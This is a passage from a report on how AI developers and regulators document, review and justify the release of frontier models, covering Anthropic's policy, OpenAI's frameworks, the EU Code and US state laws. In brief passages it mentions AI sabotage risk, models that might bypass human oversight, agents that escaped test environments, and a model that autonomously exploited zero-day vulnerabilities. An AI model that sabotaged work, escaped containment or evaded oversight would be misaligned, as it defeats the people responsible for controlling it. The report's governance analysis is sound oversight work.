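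Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several roles that another organisation might have separated. The officer can approve deployment decisions, interpret the policy and propose changes to it, and is also one of the people who receive staff reports of violations. However, staff can report anonymously, and can send their reports to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports.

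Anthropic also shares the final report with employees. At least 200 receive it unredacted, and all staff with regular security clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full text to everyone with that clearance. It explained the change by saying that some information was both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share with a growing workforce. Two hundred is still a large number of potential critics, and under the policy Anthropic relies on them to speak up if the public version leaves out too much.

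About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that the executives never sent a report to the trustees, but not that a release was a mistake or that a report gave reasons other than the ones the executives acted on.

Anthropic had already reviewed its own conduct in October 2024, after a year under the first version of the policy, and listed four shortfalls on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The internal report on the model's capabilities had disclosed the second problem. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the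 testing deadline from three months to six, so in this case the review changed the company's rules more than its conduct.

### When competitors are part of the reason

A developer may defend a release by pointing out that other companies already offer something similar. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, which counts only the risk a model adds compared with a world without it. For example, if three rivals already sell tools as good as Model K at finding software flaws, the total danger from such tools could be high, but releasing Model K might add little to it.

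The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. Each of the four companies could truthfully say that its own product made little difference, even though together they would have created the whole danger. Like the case for delay in Commey's model, the argument also depends on facts about other companies that the developer may not know well.

Anthropic allows the argument but sets extra requirements for using it. A Risk Report must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from the whole industry's systems is high, and justifies going ahead "based partly on" a marginal risk analysis, it must add the material on competitors in the last row of the table above. If the analysis "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report, in addition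 to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The two conditions leave a gap. An argument about competitors that contributed to a decision without playing a major role would require more documentation but no additional approval. The policy gives no criteria for telling a major role from a lesser one, and it generally leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer may therefore be the one who decides whether their sole authority is enough. A good record would state how much weight the comparison with competitors carried and whether Anthropic would have gone ahead without it.

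Anthropic may also have to wait because of what its competitors do. An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which the company will delay development and deployment if necessary. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk before it proceeds.

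Neither commitment applies if one serious competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot find out whether one is. According to the policy, if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research. Critics can reply that a binding commitment would matter most during such a race. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, and The Straits Times reports that it recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Readers of the record most need the evidence about competitors, because the same model and test results could lead Anthropic to wait in one year and proceed in the next.

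### Redactions and outside review

The public receives a redacted Risk Report. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or avoid helping attackers, and it says this list is not complete. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a short reason for each, though it warns that many will be very general. Readers will therefore know that the full report contains more, unlike readers of the EU's database of platform decisions.

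An external reviewer can read the private version and so assess more than a public reader can. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully assessing whether to agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can judge that a report meets both conditions. A lightly redacted report on a very powerful model would not require a review, but since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request one for any Risk Report.

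The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company selects them after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. Their published review covers whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions, including whether any redacted material bears on their disagreements.

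The timing weakens the review as a check on a particular decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The two executives have usually signed by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report. Unless that happens, reviewers have no formal part in the current decision, although one who finds a serious error can embarrass the company and influence the next decision.

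Whether the review is compulsory can depend on a difficult measurement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement in one year.

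Anthropic has to compare the current pace with two baselines: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The July revision narrowed the threshold further by excluding cases where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace level. Anthropic argues that the trend might simply continue in such cases, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The objection is that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research before meeting the threshold.

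Another ambiguity emerged in November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met. In a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

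They do not fit easily with the review rule, though. The rule applies to a report covering a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic had announced that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold and its newest released model had not. A strict reader could conclude that no model had yet triggered the duty. A more natural reading of the rule's purpose is that the duty should begin once Anthropic believes that AI is doubling the pace of research. Anthropic ought to state which reading it adopted in its record of the determination.

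Some outside review has already taken place. METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI risks, reviewed one section of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using a private version and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redacted material mattered to the findings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could in principle observe a decision as it is being made.

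### What changed from the 2025 policy

Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was narrower. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The company documented this with two kinds of report, introduced in October 2024. A capability report gathered the evidence on whether a model had reached a threshold, and a safeguards report covered whether the protections were adequate.

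Under those rules, a developer could keep its rationale short. It could state either that the model was far enough from the threshold for existing safeguards to suffice, or that the model had reached the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. It did not have to discuss the model's benefits. Readers could disagree with either rationale, but they knew what it was supposed to establish.

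This worked less well as the models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old thresholds for automated research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than the previous one. By then the threshold no longer worked as a rule, and Anthropic had to give its wider reasons because readers would have learned very little from the determination alone.

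Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic had come to consider the fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and the new version replaced them with a standard of "strong argument". It also introduced the Risk Report and dropped the promise to keep the company's own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to achieve alone from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot follow all the recommendations unilaterally.

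A Risk Report covers more of what goes into a decision than the previous approach did, including benefits and rivals, and it looks at the overall risk instead of one threshold at a time. But an outsider can more easily check whether a listed safeguard is missing than whether an argument is weak. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what good risk assessment is. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate, probably through regulation.

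In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because it relies on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time. He treats the document as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He still expects it to have some influence on the company, and considers the periodic reports and the points at which particular people can veto a decision to be among its more meaningful parts.

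His criticism concerned version 3.0, and some later revisions have strengthened the outside check. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But the revisions also support his point about how easily the text changes. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and changed the definition of the automated research threshold in two of them. The board must approve each change in consultation with the Trust, but Anthropic can publish the new text as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders are not guaranteed advance notice. A record of a model's compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore incomplete without the version number, which readers need to find out which rule the decider applied.

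### OpenAI's route from test results to approval

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The older, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

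OpenAI's governance framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. These figures help define how severe a harm must be for the process to apply, but not how probable it must be for OpenAI to refuse to release the model.

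Most of these areas have three tiers of model capability. In the lowest tier for cyberattack, a model gives roughly the help available in public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. In the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI has not yet settled on tiers for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand, so a release record may have little test evidence about it.

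Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that approximate a dangerous capability. It sets in advance the score at which a model may have reached a new tier of that capability. A low score can help rule out the tier. If the score is high, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, because the score alone does not establish that the model has reached the tier. OpenAI treats even a thorough one-off test as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

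If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had. This is sensible, but it means two models can have the same classification for different reasons. In August 2026, the company thought its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the company had gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the threshold. A record should distinguish a precautionary classification from a positive finding, because the first could reasonably lapse when better tests arrive, while reversing the second would require evidence that it was wrong.

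OpenAI next considers the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If it exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further measures. If it falls within that level, with a margin for safety, the company may approve the model for continued development, internal use or deployment. The safeguards depend on how OpenAI intends to distribute the model, so the choice between limited and general access should affect the outcome. OpenAI does not list benefits among its grounds for accepting a risk. This makes the test simpler than Anthropic's, but OpenAI could follow it closely and record why a release was tolerable without recording why it wanted to release the model.

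OpenAI must then document its justification for accepting the risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Brandes's eighth question covers the same information. If OpenAI writes the conditions precisely, they can also serve as review triggers, meaning dates, events or measured values at which the company will reopen the decision. Anthropic must report departures from the safeguards it described and set out its monitoring plans, but its rules for Risk Reports contain no equally direct instruction to state what would undermine the conclusion.

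The justification draws on the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group and of external experts, "as available and appropriate". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the group as evaluating models and reporting to OpenAI's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes it an adviser. The rule on accepting risk states that a model "may be approved" but does not specify by whom. It also does not require the justification to note any difference between the group's advice and the final decision. A reader would want to know about such a difference before almost anything else, because it would show that someone who had seen the evidence reached another conclusion.

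The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to risks from in-house models that might bypass human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, groups the company's protective measures by stage: containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment on a large scale after release. OpenAI may therefore have been using a model for some time before it considers a public release. The release record should cite the earlier decisions, because the experience of internal use is part of the evidence.

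These procedures may already be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that new monitoring was increasing its computing use by about 20 per cent. On 1 September OpenAI still classified Astra under the Preparedness Framework. That framework's description of the Critical level closely resembles that of the highest cyber tier in the governance framework, but OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. As with Anthropic, a record needs to identify the framework and its version.

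### Google DeepMind's councils

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", a test result that signals a possibly dangerous capability, the company draws up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes this rule. The 2025 text gives three examples of these bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

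The rule joins these names with "such as" and "and/or", so it leaves open whether one council, all three or some other body will approve a given plan. A committee can include people with a range of expertise and interests that two executives at Anthropic may lack. But unless the record lists the council and its members, outsiders cannot tell who had the chance to object. The councils also approve a plan for responding to a risk, which may be a separate decision from whether, when and to whom to release the model.

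### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. It shows only what the companies' rules call for, and their staff may write down more in practice.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | Not found | Not found; the intended form of release does affect the safeguards |
| Benefits weighed | Yes, against the risks, by no set method | Not among the stated grounds for accepting risk |
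| Named decider | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role | The rule on accepting risk names no approver; the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations |
| Dissent recorded | Internal criticism goes to the deciders, the board and the Trust; no duty found to name objectors or answer them | Not found |
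| Conditions for reversal | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; conditions for a particular release not found | The justification must state foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold |
| Public or internal | Risk Report public with redactions; no duty found to publish internal criticism | Framework public; no duty found to publish the justification |

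## What laws, codes and standards require

Developers chose most of the procedures in their own policies, but lawmakers now require some of the resulting documents. Most of the new rules require a developer to disclose what its tests found rather than give its reasons for releasing the model. Among the rules backed by law, only the European Union's Code of Practice clearly calls for written reasons for proceeding with a particular model, and the developer has to send these to a regulator but does not have to publish them.

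### Reasons for proceeding under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". Such risk comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to carry out these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected that chapter to bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page.

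A signatory writes a Framework, which is its general policy on risk, and a Model Report on each model or group of related models. In the Framework, it explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, usually by defining measurable tiers of capability. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin, since tests may understate what the model can do and users may defeat the safeguards. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

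Measure 7.2 of the Code is headed "Reasons for proceeding". Under it, the Model Report must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether input from outsiders such as governments informed the decision, and whether and how input from independent evaluators did.

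OpenAI's governance framework repeats the wording about foreseeable conditions almost exactly. The Code also requires the developer to update the report if one of those conditions occurs, because the developer then has grounds to believe that its justification no longer stands. Suppose the report on Model K stated that the justification would fail if outside testers obtained working exploits in more than 2 per cent of attempts. Anyone with the report and the new test results could tell when the developer had to act. If the report mentioned only "a material change in the threat environment", the developer could argue indefinitely that nothing material had changed. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to write vague conditions, and the regulator would have to object to them early.

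The description of how the developer decided goes beyond a safety case, because the developer must explain its decision as well as justify it. But the wording requires little detail about input from outsiders. A developer could report that a government agency's comments informed its decision without revealing that the agency had advised against release. For independent evaluators, it must also state how their input mattered.

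The measure has no explicit requirement to list the alternatives, weigh the benefits, name the decider or report disagreement, which are also parts of a good decision record. If Model K's board limited access to 40 firms because it found the risk of general release unacceptable, the justification would probably include this reason, since restricting access is one of the Code's remedies. If the board also wanted to avoid the cost of supporting millions of users, the report could leave that out. If the board had withheld the model altogether, it would not have needed a Model Report, which is required only before a model goes on the market.

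The Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for what. A company can comply by giving a board committee oversight of risk and giving the executives who run research or products day-to-day responsibility for it. Under this arrangement, another executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these rules and offers a checklist. A reviewer can learn from the rules whom to question about a release, but not what any of those people thought of it.

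### What the regulator and the public receive

The Code's requirements on test evidence are much longer than those on reasons. A developer must report all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and describe how it ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and explain its choice of evaluator or, if it used none, why the Code allowed this.

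The developer must send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. Because the developer must give its reasons before its test results are due, it has less chance to adapt those reasons to later events.

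Developers must also update the report after a material change in the model or its use, a serious incident or near miss, or an advance in testing that casts doubt on the old results. For their most capable models, they must give the AI Office an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Each update must include a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. If a developer deliberately makes a change to a model that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before making the change available.

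The record-keeping rules are less clear about decisions. A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation, but the paragraph on decisions sets no retention period of its own. The signatory need not store this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks for it. Dated minutes and emails would make a reliable file even if it were compiled two years later.

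The public may see none of the reasons. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, but it need not include the justification, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, or how the developer made its decision. Signatories do not need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

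The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that neglects it does not automatically break the law, but it would have to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

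### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A "large" developer, which with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its own risk framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

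Neither list includes the developer's reasons for releasing the model. The closest provision requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", which covers its general procedure rather than the grounds for a particular release. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but California does not require it to publish a justification for releasing a model under that framework.

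The law could still lead indirectly to better decision records. A large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so if the framework promised to record dissenting votes, the developer would have to record them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Inventing a safety reason for a release might break this rule, but giving no reason would not. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

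Some releases don't require a transparency report. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Model K's developer would have to publish a report if the 40 firms used the model to secure their clients' software, but not if they were mainly testing it. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

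New York has followed California closely. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which may make it easier to comply in several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the Attorney General.

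Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires similar transparency reports and makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could therefore find that a release board had skipped a review that the company's framework promised, but would not have to judge whether the board chose well.

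The table compares the three laws with the EU Code. Its information on Illinois's penalties and publication rules comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, and the retention period for audits comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers above a computing threshold; more duties for large ones | Much the same as California | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones |
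| Reasons for a particular release | Required in the Model Report | Not required | No duty found | No duty found |
| Who receives the documents | The AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for risks from internal use | The public | The public; the emergency management agency and Attorney General for audits |
| What the public sees | A summary, if necessary; it may omit the reasons | A transparency report, with redactions | A transparency report | A transparency report; an audit summary and redacted audit report |
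| How long developers keep records | Ten years for descriptions of tests and safeguards; no stated period for decisions | Five years for redacted text | Not found | Five years for redacted text; the model's lifetime plus five years for audits |
| After a breach | Fines or market restrictions, if the developer has broken the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Action by the Attorney General or the new office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

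Outsiders have few ways to use these laws to challenge a release. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits. California lets certain employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or violation, which protects people who may know the real reasons for a release.

### Voluntary standards

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, published its *Generative AI Profile*, NIST AI 600-1. The profile suggests that organisations document trade-offs and decision processes for risks within their tolerance, and it gives the release of a model as an example. This guidance is voluntary, but it covers the choice among acceptable options, which the laws largely leave out.

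NIST is more cautious in its newer draft about what a developer should publish. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates for describing datasets and models. NIST released the draft in July, invited comments until 16 September and plans to submit a revised version as a proposal for an international standard. The draft's "requirements" apply only to organisations that want to claim they conform to it.

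The model template requires only enough information to identify the model, and its field for test results is optional. The draft recommends a governance field, where a developer may describe the practices it followed and link to the resulting records, so a release record would fit there. However, the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes components such as output filters. For Model K, the template would therefore leave out the filter whose short history was the board's main reason for refusing general release.

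Amironesei and Dunietz also write that documentation can help an organisation make decisions deliberately and with reliable information, because staff have to bring together information that may be scattered among several teams. They note that the additional steps can slow a release, especially if the developer updates its models often, but that releases can also become faster if staff no longer have to search for what they need. The draft gives no measurements of these effects, so a developer cannot tell from it which to expect.

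The documentation process can also produce internal scrutiny. Amironesei and Dunietz want each organisation to appoint "documentarians", who coordinate the work and raise questions and concerns while others write about their own areas. They advise starting early, before the model is largely complete, so a documentarian's questions could still influence a choice such as Model K's 2 per cent limit.

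The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could involve more people in release decisions, but they do not in themselves require companies to write down their reasons.

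### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

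On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. The Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. It had learned of some cases from the press.

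Virkkunen did not mention asking why the companies had released particular models. But a serious incident or near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report, so the AI Office could ask a signatory whether the escapes had undermined its earlier justification and, if not, why not.

Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said that formal investigations could follow. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions from the Commission, along with calls from civil society groups for full enforcement. None of these reports mentions a fine. Virkkunen also said that several American states were investigating, but New York could not have enforced the RAISE Act because it was not yet in force.

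### Confidential or public reasons

Lawmakers have argued for both secrecy and publication, sometimes in the same law. In Senate Bill 53, California's legislators declare that transparency promotes accountability, competition and public trust, and that voluntary reporting has been too inconsistent to protect the public. In a later section, they argue for keeping incident reports, employee reports and assessments of internal use confidential because disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

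Security is a strong reason not to publish some parts of a decision record. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation can help people misuse or attack a model and can reveal products in development. Even a reason that looks harmless can help an attacker. If Model K's board published that its filter had run for only two weeks, it would be pointing attackers to the filter. The conditions that would defeat a justification may be even more sensitive, since a precise list of them could serve as a list of weaknesses.

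Confidentiality may also encourage candour. A board member might write "I doubt that this filter will last a month" for colleagues and a regulator, but not for journalists and rival companies. If lawyers expect the reasons to be published, they may reduce them to useless phrases. But some people will still be guarded in a confidential filing, because the regulator can impose fines. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to reveal their decisions, and think this can give outsiders more reason to trust the product. That expectation could also make staff less honest in what they write, even if it makes them decide more carefully.

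The case for publishing the reasons depends partly on how much a regulator can do alone. A confidential report is useful only if someone has the time and knowledge to challenge it, and the Commission has already had to learn about some incidents from newspapers. Outside researchers could notice a weak argument that officials had missed, and customers could learn what a limited release does not establish. The public also has a claim to the reasons because it bears much of the risk. Whether Model K's benefits justify a small chance of serious misuse is partly a question of values, and neither the company nor the regulator has special authority on those.

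Much of a decision record could be public without helping attackers. The options the board considered, the vote, the benefits it expected and the date of the next review are mostly safe to disclose, but the details of successful exploits are not. California already requires developers that redact a published document to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. If the EU applied that rule to the reasons for proceeding, the AI Office could still read the sensitive passages, and the public would at least know what kind of reason each redaction concealed.

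## What the public record says about release decisions of 2026

The law lets most developers keep their reasons private, so what outsiders know about a release depends largely on what the company chooses to publish. Six decisions from 2026 show how much these disclosures can vary. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and released its successors in June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic announced a pause on general releases.

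A reader can ask the same seven questions about each decision: what the developer was deciding, which options it named, what evidence settled the matter, what benefits it weighed, who decided, what would change the decision, and when somebody wrote the reason down. This list is shorter than Brandes's, but it adds questions about options and benefits.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to the public. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, is more than 240 pages long and includes about one page on how the company made this decision.

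That page does include a reason for the decision. In testing, the model had, without human help, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The same skill could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, so Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners "to prioritize its use for cyber defense". Readers can see how the test result led to the limited release, and can disagree with that reasoning.

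In a footnote, Anthropic adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The risk assessment under that policy would, if anything, suggest a general release. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones to be low even if everyone had access. It judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Anthropic restricted the model because of the danger of cyberattack, which is not among these four risks.

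Earlier system cards titled this part "Release decision process". Anthropic renamed it "RSP risk assessment process", partly because it had not released the model and partly because the assessment also informs other choices, such as whether to continue training. The new name is more accurate, because the four ratings were not the grounds for the decision.

The card is less helpful on the other questions. Anthropic mentions general release and partner access, but doesn't explain why it could not have given the public a version with the cyber functions blocked, as it did two months later. The benefit it mentions is the partners' defensive work, and it doesn't discuss what everyone else would lose by waiting. The card identifies the decision-maker only as "we". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's risk analysis, but that is a separate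 matter from who may use the model.

The dates are also incomplete. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. This was Anthropic's first such review before internal use, prompted by early signs in training that pointed to a very capable model. The card appeared six weeks later. Anthropic's account doesn't include the date it decided against general release.

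Anthropic reports that it discovered oversights late in the evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also concedes that its judgements of capability depend increasingly on opinion and less on results that are easy to interpret. These admissions make the word "low" less reliable. They might also have justified caution about the release, but Anthropic doesn't present them as a reason for it.

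### What had changed by June

In June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block work in risky areas. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some of those filters, went only to trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. In the system card for both, Anthropic (2026) credits the public release to new safeguards that "enable us to safely release it for general use". These safeguards are classifiers, programs that detect requests on particular topics. If a Fable 5 user asks for help with a cyber task, for example, the app passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal by default.

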